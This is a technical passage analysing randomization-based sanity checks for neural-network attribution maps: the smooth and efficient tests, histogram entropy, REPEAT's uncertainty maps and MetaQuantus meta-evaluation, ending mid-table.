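SmoothGrad reduces gradient noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that averaging cancels the noise but keeps the main signal. The same step can reveal a similarity that noise has hidden.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the signals in a method's maps before and after randomization each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6. Each map also contains independent noise with a variance of 3, so its total variance is 4. The covariance between the maps is still 0.6, because independent noise adds nothing to it. The measured correlation is therefore 0.6/4, or 0.15, and the method appears to have responded strongly to randomization.

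Averaging N maps with independent noise divides the variance of the noise by N. With 50 maps, it drops from 3 to 0.06, and the correlation rises to 0.6/1.06, or about 0.57. In general, if the signals correlate at ρ and the noise has r times the variance of the signal,

measured correlation = ρ / (1 + r/N)

The table compares this method with a noise-free one whose signals also correlate at 0.6. Any gap between the two comes from noise alone.

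| Copies averaged (N) | Noisy method | Noise-free method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Most of the gap closes within the first 20 copies, and copies beyond 50 add little. Real networks will do somewhat worse because the gradients of neighbouring images share part of their noise. Averaging 50 copies therefore removes less noise than averaging 50 copies with independent noise would.

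Averaging cannot help if a method has no signal, because ρ is then zero and the measured correlation stays at zero whatever N is. If the method returns random numbers with a mean of zero, the average of 50 such maps is, after rescaling, another map of random numbers, so the method would get a near-perfect score in the smooth test as well. The smooth test can correct the scores of methods that mix signal with noise, but it does not remove the flaw that Theorem 1 describes.

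### The procedure

For an image x, a class y and a trained network f, the smooth test works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Compute the attribution map of every copy with the trained network, always for class y, and average the N maps.
3. Randomize a layer of the network.
4. Compute the maps of the same N copies with the altered network and average them.
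5. Rescale the two averages and measure their similarity.
6. Randomize the next layer and repeat from step 4, until every layer is random.

If Φ stands for the attribution method and f_l for the network after the randomization of l layers, the score at that stage is

q_l = SSIM( (1/N) Σᵢ Φ(x + ηᵢ, f, y), (1/N) Σᵢ Φ(x + ηᵢ, f_l, y) ), with ηᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

The experimenter has to average the maps before comparing them. If the experimenter instead compared the maps copy by copy and averaged the 50 scores, each comparison would still be between two noisy maps. In the example above, each correlation would be about 0.15, and so would their average.

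Hedström and colleagues randomize the layers bottom-up in their experiments, but their written definition leaves the order unclear. It describes randomization in a "bottom-down fashion" and counts the layers from last to first, but it uses the symbol they reserve for bottom-up order.

A more serious problem is that Hedström and colleagues print the standard deviation of the noise as 0.2/(x_max − x_min), which divides the noise level by the range of pixel values. The rule they cite, from Smilkov and colleagues, defines the noise level as σ/(x_max − x_min), where σ is the standard deviation. The level should therefore be multiplied by the range to find σ.

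For pixel values between 0 and 1, both formulas give 0.2. For an image with values from −2 to 2, the range is 4, so a noise level of 20% means a σ of 0.8. The printed formula gives 0.05, a noise level of 1.25%. Smilkov and colleagues got their best maps at levels of 10% to 20%. The formula may be a slip in notation, since 0.2 is the upper end of the recommended noise levels. But anyone who follows it literally will smooth the maps much less than intended, or much more if the pixel range is below 1.

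The definition also requires the size of the noise to stay below a bound ε with high probability. Hedström and colleagues give no value for ε, so in practice σ alone determines how far the copies lie from the original image.

### Results on ImageNet

Hedström and colleagues compared the smooth test at N = 50 with N = 1 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using VGG-16, ResNet-18 and seven attribution methods. They treat N = 1 as equivalent to the original test, although strictly, under the formula, it means comparing the maps of one noisy copy. They used SSIM and bottom-up order in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of averaging.

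SSIM rose considerably for gradient-based methods, including Gradient, Saliency and SmoothGrad. These were the largest increases, and a higher SSIM is a worse result. LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The largest difference in SSIM between attribution methods fell from about 0.38 to about 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to about 0.46 on ResNet-18.

To choose N, Hedström and colleagues computed the area under each method's SSIM curve for N = 1, 20, 50 and 300. The areas changed steeply up to 50, especially for gradient-based methods, but only slightly between 50 and 300. They recommend 50 as a compromise between accuracy and computing time, because the smooth test computes N maps for every map in the original test. Smilkov and colleagues had also chosen 50, by eye, because their pictures changed little with more copies.

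### How much of the gap noise explains

These changes are in the direction expected from Theorem 1. Methods with noisy gradients had an advantage, and they lost some of it when averaging reduced the noise. But the largest gap shrank by only about 0.04 on each network, roughly a tenth of the original gap on VGG-16 and a twelfth on ResNet-18. In the invented example, where two methods differed only in their noise, averaging 50 copies closed more than nine tenths of the gap.

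On this evidence, noise explains a small part of the difference between the best and worst methods. The exact share is uncertain, partly because the largest gap depends on only two methods at a single stage of randomization, and the methods in between could have moved much closer together without changing it. Bottom-up order had also already narrowed the differences, so the figures measure only noise's contribution to the remaining gap. Hedström and colleagues did not report the same comparison in top-down order, the order used for the original verdicts.

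Averaging may also have left much of the noise. If the experiments used the printed formula for σ, the copies may have been too similar for the noise in their maps to cancel. Strong shattering in the randomized network could have a similar effect. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in networks without skip connections, the average gradient over a batch of images shrinks with depth because the noise overwhelms what the images have in common. An average map from such a network may be mostly leftover noise. Rescaling would then enlarge that noise to the magnitude of a normal map, and the similarity would stay low.

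However, part of the rise in SSIM may be unrelated to noise removal. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for other reasons, such as random noise affecting different textures differently. If input noise suppresses the same textures in the trained and randomized networks, their maps will become more alike even if their original gradients were not noisy.

Noise alone can't easily explain why SmoothGrad was among the methods whose scores worsened most. Its maps were already averages over 20 noisy copies, so further averaging should have changed them little. In the example, going from 20 copies to 1,000 raises the correlation only from 0.52 to 0.60. If the noise were strong enough, most of it could remain after averaging 20 copies, but then the curves for gradient-based methods should have kept changing well beyond N = 50, and they flattened out.

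Absolute values may be part of the explanation. Hedström and colleagues take them for Saliency and SmoothGrad, but do not state whether they do so before or after averaging over the noisy copies. Suppose a pixel scores 2 for one copy and −2 for another. The average is 2 if absolute values are taken first and 0 if they are taken afterwards. Averaging absolute values therefore maps how strong the fluctuations around zero are at each pixel instead of cancelling them. If they are strongest along an object's edges in both networks, the two maps will look alike even if the signed gradients are unrelated. This cannot be the full explanation, because Gradient keeps its signs and its score also worsened.

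A direct check would be to add a known amount of noise to the maps of a low-noise method, such as LRP-z+, and see whether the smooth test restores the original score. Repeating this at several noise levels would show how much of the remaining gap between methods could still be due to noise.

The remaining gaps of 0.34 and 0.46 are large on a scale where identical maps score 1. This fits poorly with Hedström and colleagues' later remark that the margins between methods were small. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+ seem to have little noise for averaging to remove, and neither Theorem 1 nor gradient shattering explains why their maps stay so similar. The maps may take some of their structure from the image whatever the weights are, which is the fault the original test was designed to detect.

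### Whether to remove the noise at all

The smooth test scores an averaged attribution map, but a doctor who looks at a Gradient map of a scan sees the noise as well as the signal. Hedström and colleagues concede that noisiness is arguably a property of the attribution method, and that removing it before evaluation may give results that do not carry over to real use.

One can also argue that the fluctuations are accurate. The gradient is the exact rate at which the class score changes, and its fluctuations come from the trained weights, unlike the values in a random attribution, which have no connection to the network. A Gradient map that changes completely when the weights do passes the test in the literal sense. Smilkov and colleagues likewise allow that pixels that seem randomly scattered could be central to how a network reaches its decision.

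Their own experiment makes this less likely, though. The derivatives changed sharply between images that looked the same and that the network classified correctly. A user can learn little about the decision from a map that changes this much while the decision stays the same. Binder and colleagues similarly describe the gradient in deep networks as largely decoupled from the prediction.

This is a good reason not to reward noise when testing how well a method reflects the weights. But the noise still matters, because a method that mostly shows its users noise has a serious fault, which the smooth test hides. Publishing scores with and without averaging would show how much each method gains from noise, and the scores without averaging would still describe the maps that people use.

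The objection does not apply if users already smooth their maps. *NoiseTunnel*, part of the attribution library Captum, adds noise to copies of the input, applies any chosen attribution method to them and averages the resulting maps. If users choose the same noise level and number of copies as the smooth test, the test evaluates the maps they see. Smilkov and colleagues also smoothed the maps from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and found that both became more coherent.

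### When the methods become alike

The comparison lists Gradient and SmoothGrad separately, but the smooth test averages Gradient maps over 50 noisy copies of the input, exactly as SmoothGrad does with 50 samples. Any score for Gradient in this test is therefore a score for a version of SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad itself goes through two rounds of averaging. Hedström and colleagues used 20 copies for the method and 50 for the test, so each final map averages 1,000 gradients. If their noise levels were 10% and 20% of the pixel range, the two rounds together amount to a single round at about 22%, because the variances of independent noise add up:

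√(0.10² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.22

The smooth test then compares Gradient averaged over 50 noisy copies at a noise level of 20% with Gradient averaged over 1,000 copies at 22%. By far the most important remaining difference is the treatment of signs, so the test's scores cannot show whether SmoothGrad improves on Gradient.

Hedström and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the same problem for NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights instead of the image. They offer no remedy. One option would be to exclude methods with built-in smoothing from the comparison. Another would be to match the total amount of noise and the number of copies across methods, but Gradient and SmoothGrad would then be the same method.

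### Choosing the noise

The smooth test adds two settings to the original, N and σ. N is easier to choose, because a larger value brings the average closer to its limit and the only drawback is computing time. Increasing σ changes the limit itself. If σ is very small, the copies are almost identical and their attributions contain almost the same noise, so averaging removes little of it. If σ is very large, the average no longer describes the network's behaviour near the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that even ordinary SmoothGrad gives slightly less precise local attributions than the plain gradient.

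Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise range of 10% to 20% by looking at maps from an Inception network, and observed that the best level depends on the image. A level that produces clear maps need not be best for comparing a trained network with a randomized one. Hedström and colleagues varied N but reported results for only one value of σ, so it is unknown whether another value would have closed more of the gap or changed the order of the methods.

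Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. If black is 0, Gaussian noise makes a black pixel negative in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024), which proposes a different way of sampling the copies, argues that such values add noise to SmoothGrad maps. It measures this noise by the probability that a sampled value falls out of bounds, which it reports as about 12.6%. Clipping keeps the values in range, but then the noise no longer averages to zero for very dark or very bright pixels.

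Outside images, there may be no harmless amount of noise. A photograph with slightly altered pixels still shows the same object, but small independent changes to temperature and pressure could produce a state of the atmosphere that never occurs. Hedström and colleagues name climate data as a field where tuning σ and N may not be possible.

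## Measuring the rise in complexity: the efficient test

The smooth test still compares maps by similarity, using SSIM, so a method that returns random numbers can do well in it. Hedström and colleagues designed the efficient test to avoid that comparison. The experimenter measures how disordered the attribution map is for the trained network and for the fully randomized network, then reports the relative rise from the first to the second. Random numbers are equally disordered in both cases, so they score about zero.

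Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map depends on the weights, and they counted any change in the map as evidence that it does. The efficient test counts a change in a method's favour only if the map becomes more disordered. Its validity therefore depends on how strong the reasons are for expecting a faithful map to become more disordered when the weights are randomized.

### The score and the histogram

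Let e be the map for the trained network, ê the map for the fully randomized network, and ξ a measure of complexity. The score for one image is

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

The score is positive if complexity rose and negative if it fell. A rise from 2.0 to 3.0 gives a score of 0.50, and a rise from 4.0 to 4.4 gives 0.10.

Hedström and colleagues measure complexity by histogram entropy. They sort the map's scores into B bins by value, count the pixels in each bin and divide by the total to get the bin's share pᵢ. The entropy is

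ξ(e) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. Suppose a map's eight pixels are sorted into four bins. If all the pixels fall into one bin, the entropy is 0. If the bins hold 4, 2, 1 and 1 pixels, it is 1.21, and if each holds 2, it reaches its maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. The experiments used 100 bins, for which the maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61. The base of the logarithm changes the entropies but not the score, because the score is a ratio.

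Hedström and colleagues list three advantages of the histogram: it keeps the signs of the attributions, normalizes them implicitly, and lets the experimenter adapt the number of bins to the data. The implicit normalization works if the bins have equal widths and run from the map's smallest score to its largest. Doubling every score then doubles the width of every bin, so each pixel stays in the same bin.

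The histogram's entropy captures only part of the information in the signs. Positive and negative scores go into different bins, but reversing every sign mirrors the histogram, so the maps (4, −3, 1) and (−4, 3, −1), for example, have the same entropy.

### Unequal room for improvement

The entropy cannot exceed 4.61, so a method whose maps start at 4.0 can score at most about 0.15, even if randomization turns them into perfectly uniform noise. A method whose maps start at 2.0 can score up to 1.30.

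Hedström and colleagues count the division by the initial complexity among the test's main strengths, because it accounts for how complex each method's maps are at the start and so makes scores more comparable across methods and models. But it also gives methods very different ranges of possible scores. One could just as reasonably divide the rise by the largest rise possible from the starting value. The order of the two methods would then reverse, with the one that went from 2.0 to 3.0 scoring 1.0/2.61, or 0.38, and the one that went from 4.0 to 4.4 scoring 0.4/0.61, or 0.66.

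Very low starting values cause the opposite problem. A rise of 0.4 gives a score of 0.10 when the starting value is 4.0, but 2.00 when it is 0.2. A few images with very simple maps can therefore dominate a method's average score.

A high starting entropy arguably counts against a method, since a map that already looks like noise for the trained network is of little use. But this fault in the map is separate from whether the map depends on the weights.

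### Why complexity should rise

The case for the test consists of three claims:

1. A fully randomized network has a higher output entropy than a trained one, because it spreads its predicted probabilities more evenly over the classes.
2. A faithful attribution map of such a network is less informative.
3. A less informative map has a higher histogram entropy.

Hedström and colleagues support the claim about output entropy by measuring it as randomization proceeds. The claim is plausible for ordinary networks, since a trained classifier usually puts most of the probability on one class and nothing has trained a random one to do so. But whether it holds depends on the size of the random weights. If they are large enough, the class scores lie far apart, and the network assigns nearly all the probability to one arbitrary class.

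The step from the output to the map is weaker. Output entropy describes how probability is distributed over classes, while histogram entropy describes how many pixels receive each score, and neither determines the other. Suppose a linear classifier without bias terms gives two classes the scores 4 and 0 for some image. The probabilities are 98% and 2%, and the output entropy is 0.13 bits. Multiplying every weight by 0.01 changes the scores to 0.04 and 0, which brings the probabilities close to 50% each and raises the output entropy to almost 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. The Gradient map also shrinks by a factor of 100, but its histogram entropy stays the same, as it should, because the relative importance of the pixels has not changed.

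The claim that an uninformative map has high entropy also has a counterexample. In *Playing the network backward*, LIME and KernelSHAP produced constant maps for a fully random network. These maps were uninformative but correct, because hiding patches had no effect on the output. All the pixels of a constant map fall into one bin, so its entropy is zero and its score on the efficient test is −1, the lowest possible.

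In *REPEAT*, a paper on uncertainty in explanations, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) give a shorter argument that does not use the output entropy. They expect a random model's explanations to be mostly random, and therefore high in entropy, and a trained model's explanations to be more focused, and therefore lower in entropy. This is closer to how people look at attribution maps, but "focused" usually refers to where the attribution lies in the image, which the histogram does not record.

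DEEL's *Complexity*, a page of software documentation, describes an entropy over pixels that comes closer to this meaning. It reaches its maximum, ln(H × W) for a map of height H and width W, when every pixel has the same score, and its minimum when a single pixel has all of the attribution. Histogram entropy is at or near zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a perfectly focused map from a perfectly flat one.

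### What the test costs

For a network with 16 layers, the original test needs 17 maps per image, one from the trained network and one after each step of the cascade. The smooth test computes each of these for 50 noisy copies of the image, for a total of 850 maps, while the efficient test needs 2.

The difference matters most for slow methods. Hedström and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 20 steps, so each map takes 20 gradient computations. The table also shows how much computation the original and smooth tests would take if they compared only the trained and the fully randomized network.

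| Test | Maps per image | Gradient computations for Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 2 | 40 |
| Original, all layers | 17 | 340 |
| Original, end state only | 2 | 40 |
| Smooth, all layers | 850 | 17,000 |
| Smooth, end state only | 100 | 2,000 |

The efficient test needs less computation than the original only because it skips the intermediate stages. Computing SSIM at full randomization requires the same two maps, so the reduced computation is a reason to test only the end state, but not to prefer entropy to similarity.

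### The entropy curves

Hedström and colleagues tested the measure on all ten recurring attribution methods, from Gradient to LRP-z+. As a control, they added a random attribution, which draws every score from a uniform distribution. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 300 ImageNet images, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The LeNets had reached accuracies of 98.14% on MNIST and 87.44% on Fashion MNIST.

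Although the score depends only on the two end points, they also recorded the entropy after each step of bottom-up randomization. The shape of the curves varied considerably between networks and datasets, which they had expected, partly because of the skip connections in ResNets. They gave this variation as a reason to ignore the intermediate stages, since a practitioner would find such curves hard to interpret.

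None of the ten methods reached the entropy of the random attribution, even with every weight randomized, and none had the best score on all four tasks. Hedström and colleagues treat the random attribution as the limit that a perfectly faithful method would reach, and conclude that all ten perform poorly in absolute terms.

That conclusion depends on the choice of control. Uniform noise spreads its values evenly over the bins, so it has the maximum histogram entropy. Other noise is just as random but has a lower entropy, because most of its values lie close together and a few lie far out. The table gives approximate entropies for a map of 224 × 224 independent random values, and the test score a method would get if its maps for the trained network had an entropy of 3.0.

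| Distribution of the random scores | Histogram entropy | Score from a start of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Normal | 3.9 | 0.30 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 3.2 | 0.08 |

All three maps are pure noise, yet their scores range from 0.53 to 0.08. In a deep random network, the gradient for a pixel is a sum over many paths, and such sums tend to cluster around zero instead of spreading out evenly. Even an exact map of that network's gradient should therefore score below the limit. If the control had used normally distributed numbers, the limit would have been about 3.9 on ImageNet, and some of the methods might have reached it.

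On MNIST, some methods cannot get near the entropy limit, whether the network is trained or random. If black has the value zero, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients give every black pixel a score of zero. Black pixels fill most of a typical image, so nearly 80% of the map falls in one bin. Even if the rest were spread evenly over the other 99 bins, the entropy would be only about 1.4. Grad-CAM has a milder form of the problem because it sets negative values to zero. If that affects half the pixels, its entropy cannot exceed 3.0.

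Hedström and colleagues also plotted the entropy of each network's output alongside the curves for the maps, as a guide to how the complexity of an ideal explanation should change. None of the methods reproduced the output curve. The researchers found this unsurprising because a network has far more parameters than an explanation has dimensions. But the curves were on different scales. The output entropy, calculated in bits, can reach 9.97 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 3.32 for the ten MNIST classes, while the maximum for the maps depends on the number of bins.

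No attribution method was best on every task, and this finding does not depend on any limit. It is a good reason not to choose a method by its efficient-test score on one dataset, although it could also have arisen because the measure itself depends on the data.

### Changes that the histogram misses

A histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels in a trained network's map turns the picture of a dog into speckle, and SSIM falls almost to zero. The histogram doesn't change, so the efficient score is exactly zero.

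Real maps could come close to this. Suppose the trained network's map highlights the dog, and the random network's map highlights a patch of grass of the same size with a similar spread of scores. The method responded strongly to the loss of the trained weights, but it scores about zero. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the map did not change at all or that it changed completely but kept the same entropy.

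The measure can also detect a large change where a similarity measure detects none. Suppose the random network's map has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each pixel's score for the trained network is the cube of its score for the random one. Both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, the worst result in the original test. But cubing moves most of the scores into the lowest bins, so the entropy rises from about 3.9 for the trained network to 4.6 for the random one, and the method scores 0.18.

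Negative scores are also easy to misread as failures. If randomization lowers a map's entropy by a fifth, the score is −0.20, but the map has still changed. If the method returns the same map when run twice on the same network, the change must come from the weights, so the method passes on the original question of whether it depends on them.

Reporting a similarity score for the same pair of maps would resolve most of these ambiguities without computing any more maps. A zero on the efficient test with an SSIM near 1 would indicate an unchanged map, while a zero with a low SSIM would indicate a map that changed without becoming more complex. The similarity score would still favour noisy methods, but the entropy of the trained network's map would help identify them. Hedström and colleagues suggest combining the smooth and efficient tests in future work because the two work differently.

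### The influence of a single pixel

Bins that run from the smallest score to the largest depend on the two most extreme pixels in the map. Suppose 10,000 pixels have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives the maximum entropy of 4.61. If one pixel's score rises to 10, the bins have to cover ten times the range, so the other 9,999 pixels fit into ten bins and the entropy drops to 2.30.

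The method scores 1.00 if only the trained network's map contains this pixel and −0.50 if only the random network's map does, although the maps are otherwise identical.

The histogram's implicit normalization thus has the same problem that Binder and colleagues saw in dividing a map by its largest value. Gradient maps are again the most vulnerable because they have a few extreme pixels. Capping the scores before binning them, as Smilkov and colleagues did for display, would make the entropy more stable but would add another setting to a test that was meant to need few.

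### Bins, objects and tasks

Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bins is a new setting that may need adapting to the task or the size of the maps. They chose 100 because it worked well across their tasks and methods. They also tried the Freedman–Diaconis rule and Scott's rule, two standard formulas for choosing bins from the data, but the results were inconsistent. They note that these rules rest on assumptions, such as normally distributed data, that do not hold for every attribution method. The rules could also give the two maps different numbers of bins. With 50 bins for one and 200 for the other, their maximum entropies would differ by 1.39 before any weight had changed.

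The result still depends on how many bins are used, even if that number is fixed. For a large map with a smooth distribution of scores, using ten times as many bins adds about ln 10, or 2.3, to every entropy. The rise stays the same, but the entropy it is divided by grows, so every score shrinks, though not all by the same proportion. With 100 bins, a method whose entropy rises from 3.0 to 3.4 scores 0.133 and ranks above one whose entropy rises from 4.0 to 4.5, which scores 0.125. With 1,000 bins, the scores are about 0.075 and 0.079, so the order reverses.

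There is no agreed number of bins. OpenXAI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a different toolkit, gives a default of 10 for that toolkit's histogram entropy, which lowers the maximum from 4.61 to 2.30.

Hedström and colleagues also name object size as a limit, and its effect could be large. Suppose a map gives every background pixel a score of zero and spreads the object's pixels evenly over the other 99 bins. If the object fills half the image, the entropy is about 3.0, and the highest possible score is 0.54. If it fills a tenth of the image, the entropy is about 0.8, and the highest possible score is 4.9. The same method could therefore get very different scores on datasets of close-ups and of distant objects. In satellite images, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, found complexity metrics unreliable for classes that cover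 a large area, though randomization metrics were more stable.

The remaining limitation they list is that scores may vary with the task, partly because images differ in their number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, or about eight per bin, so chance makes the bins uneven and even uniform noise has an entropy of only about 4.54. A 224 × 224 map has about 500 pixels per bin, and the effect disappears. The difference is small compared with the effect of black pixels or object size, but it makes the control depend on the dataset.

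### Uncertainty estimates: REPEAT

Wickstrøm and colleagues applied the efficient test to something other than attribution maps. They study networks that turn an image into a representation, which is a list of numbers that other programs can use, rather than into a class. An existing method, RELAX, finds the pixels that matter for a representation by hiding random parts of the image and measuring how similar the new representation is to the original. It also reports an uncertainty for each pixel, based on how much that pixel's importance varies.

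Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that this is the wrong kind of uncertainty. If a pixel scores 5.6 ± 1.2 and any score above 2 counts as important, its exact score is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it is important. Their method, REPEAT, runs RELAX ten times with new random masks. Each time, it marks pixels as important if they score at least the map's average. It estimates the probability p that a pixel is important, giving more weight to higher scores, and reports p(1 − p) as the uncertainty. This is zero for a pixel that never reaches the threshold and highest when p is one half.

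The REPEAT evaluation checks whether the uncertainty maps respond to the weights. It uses the efficient test because the original required too much computation for a broad comparison. With about 1,000 masks per run, each REPEAT map takes about 10,000 passes through the network. The efficient test needs two maps, or about 20,000 passes per image, whereas randomizing the 50 layers of a ResNet-50 one after another would take about 510,000.

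They compared REPEAT with RELAX and with versions of Saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients that they had adapted to representations. For these three, they blanked out a random half of the input ten times and used the standard deviation of the ten maps as the uncertainty. The table shows average scores on 1,000 images from each of two photograph collections, PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

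| Method | PASCAL-VOC, ResNet-50 | PASCAL-VOC, ViT | MS-COCO, ResNet-50 | MS-COCO, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPEAT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| RELAX | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Saliency | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.23 | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.11 |

REPEAT was the only method with positive scores, and Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that only REPEAT passes the sanity check. Three repetitions of the REPEAT and RELAX experiments gave the same figures to the precision reported, so random variation in the masks does not explain the gap between the two methods.

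REPEAT's uncertainty maps become more complex when the weights are random, while those of the other methods become simpler. This does not show that the other methods ignore the weights, since their maps also change. The argument from output entropy does not carry over either, because a representation has no class probabilities. That leaves the intuition that a random network should produce more disordered maps, which is less obvious for uncertainty. If a method were equally unsure about every pixel when the network was random, it would produce a flat map, which has an entropy of zero.

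REPEAT's design may also contribute to its lead. Pixels that never reach the threshold have an uncertainty of exactly zero, so they all share a bin. This keeps the entropy low for the trained network and leaves plenty of room for it to rise. If half the pixels are in this group, the entropy with 100 bins is at most 3.0. The adapted methods don't have this extra room, because a standard deviation is rarely exactly zero. The rise could still be a proper response to the weights if pixels that were clearly unimportant to the trained network start to cross the threshold in some of the ten runs. Counting the zeros before and after randomization would show how much of the score comes from them.

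A separate comparison in the same paper helps to explain RELAX's result. It uses the entropy over pixels, which is at most 10.82 for a 224 × 224 map. On PASCAL-VOC with the ResNet-50, RELAX's uncertainty maps have an entropy of 10.82, so they are almost completely flat even for the trained network, while REPEAT's have 9.97. This comparison involves no randomization and supports the claim that REPEAT is more selective.

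Wickstrøm and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar images, using satellite pictures alongside the photographs. They measured how well the uncertainty separates the two kinds of image on a scale from 0 (reversed order) to 1 (perfect separation). With PASCAL-VOC and the ResNet-50, REPEAT scored 1.000 and RELAX 0.000, in line with the efficient test. But Integrated Gradients scored 0.998 despite scoring −0.17 in the efficient test. A method can therefore have a negative efficient score even when its uncertainty estimates separate the two kinds of image almost perfectly.

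## How reliable the revised tests are as measurements

Nobody can check a metric for attribution maps against a known answer, so if the original test and the efficient test disagree about a method, there is no correct map to show which test is right. Wickstrøm and colleagues had a known answer for checking their uncertainty estimates, because they knew which images were unfamiliar to the network.

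*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) describes why it is hard to check a metric that scores explanations. A network makes a prediction, an attribution method explains it, and the metric scores the explanation. Labels show whether the prediction is right, but no labels exist for the explanation, so we can't tell whether the metric scored it correctly. Datasets with deliberately planted relevant features don't fully solve the problem, because the network may have learned to rely on something else.

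They conclude that researchers can't directly test a metric's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is supposed to, but can test its reliability, meaning whether it gives consistent results under consistent conditions. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid.

*The Price of Freedom*, which treats tuning a metric's settings as a form of attack, reports that minor adjustments can substantially change the outcome of an evaluation. The revised randomization tests added settings of this kind, such as the noise level and the number of bins, so their reliability is worth testing.

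### The MetaQuantus procedure

MetaQuantus is a framework and software package for meta-evaluation, which means testing an evaluation metric. The experimenter disturbs the inputs or the weights and records how the metric's scores change. A good metric's scores should hardly change when the disturbance is minor, meaning the predicted class stays the same, but should change a lot when it is disruptive, meaning the model predicts a different class.

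The MetaQuantus paper suggests disturbing images by adding a random number to every pixel, between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor disturbance and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. For the weights, it suggests multiplying each by a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.001 for a minor disturbance or 2.0 for a disruptive one. If the spread is a standard deviation, the disruptive version reverses the sign of about 31% of the weights.

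The experimenter repeats each disturbance K times and computes four numbers between 0 and 1:

1. **Scores after minor disturbance (S₁).** A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each image's score before and after, and checks whether rises outweigh falls or the reverse. S₁ is the average p-value, which is high if there is no sign of a shift.
2. **Scores after disruption (S₂).** This is 1 minus the average p-value of the same comparison, so a clear shift now counts in the metric's favour.
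3. **Rankings after minor disturbance (R₁).** The metric ranks several attribution methods on each image. R₁ is the share of ranks that stay the same.
4. **Rankings after disruption (R₂).** Despite its name, this number does not compare the methods with each other. It is the share of scores, over all images and methods, that get worse.

The result is their average, which Hedström and colleagues call the meta-consistency score:

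MC = (S₁ + S₂ + R₁ + R₂) / 4

Suppose a metric gets 0.40, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Its scores shift somewhat after tiny disturbances (0.40), but 80% of its ranks stay the same (0.80). After disruption, its scores shift clearly (0.90), and 70% of them get worse (0.70). MC is the mean of the four values, 0.70. If these values came from disturbing the inputs, and disturbing the weights gave an MC of 0.60, the metric's final score would be the mean of the two, 0.65.

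### What the scale means

A useless metric can score 0.5 on this scale, which runs from 0 to 1. In the MetaQuantus paper, Hedström and colleagues tested a metric that returned the same scores for any input. It got 1 for both minor disturbances and 0 for both disruptions, for an average of 0.5. Another useless metric, which drew its scores at random from a different range after each disturbance, averaged about 0.31. A metric therefore has to score well above 0.5 before its result means much.

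The top of the scale is also hard to reach because the test uses a p-value to measure similarity. If a minor disturbance moves the scores up and down at random, with no overall shift, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. Only a metric whose scores stay exactly the same is certain to get a p-value of 1. A metric whose scores change slightly at random, but which is otherwise perfect, would get about (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.875. The ImageNet results in the MetaQuantus paper are consistent with this, since 15 of the 20 values of S₁ for ten metrics lie between 0.45 and 0.60.

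The p-value also does not reflect the absolute size of a shift. If the scores of 300 images all rise by 0.0001, the p-value is practically zero, and the metric loses as many points as if the scores had all risen by 0.5. More images make small shifts easier to detect, so scores from datasets of different sizes are not strictly comparable.

### Results for the three tests

In their 2024 paper, Hedström and colleagues applied MetaQuantus to the original, smooth and efficient tests. They used the same four dataset-network pairs and the same numbers of images as for the entropy curves. They made five disturbances of each kind (K = 5) and ran the whole procedure three times.

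Because the ranking part needs several attribution methods, they formed four groups at random:

- M2: Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP
- M3: Saliency, Input×Gradient and LRP-z+
- M4: Gradient, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε and Guided Backpropagation
- M5: Saliency, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε and Guided Backpropagation

The table gives the MC scores, averaged over input and weight disturbances, with their standard deviations.

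| Data and network | Group | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | M2 | 0.594 ± 0.088 | 0.613 ± 0.119 | 0.625 ± 0.002 |
| | M3 | 0.653 ± 0.058 | 0.610 ± 0.083 | 0.717 ± 0.012 |
| | M4 | 0.617 ± 0.033 | 0.643 ± 0.005 | 0.677 ± 0.091 |
| | M5 | 0.647 ± 0.057 | 0.680 ± 0.023 | 0.626 ± 0.064 |
| MNIST, LeNet | M2 | 0.550 ± 0.030 | 0.608 ± 0.111 | 0.690 ± 0.051 |
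| | M3 | 0.600 ± 0.048 | 0.580 ± 0.006 | 0.740 ± 0.036 |
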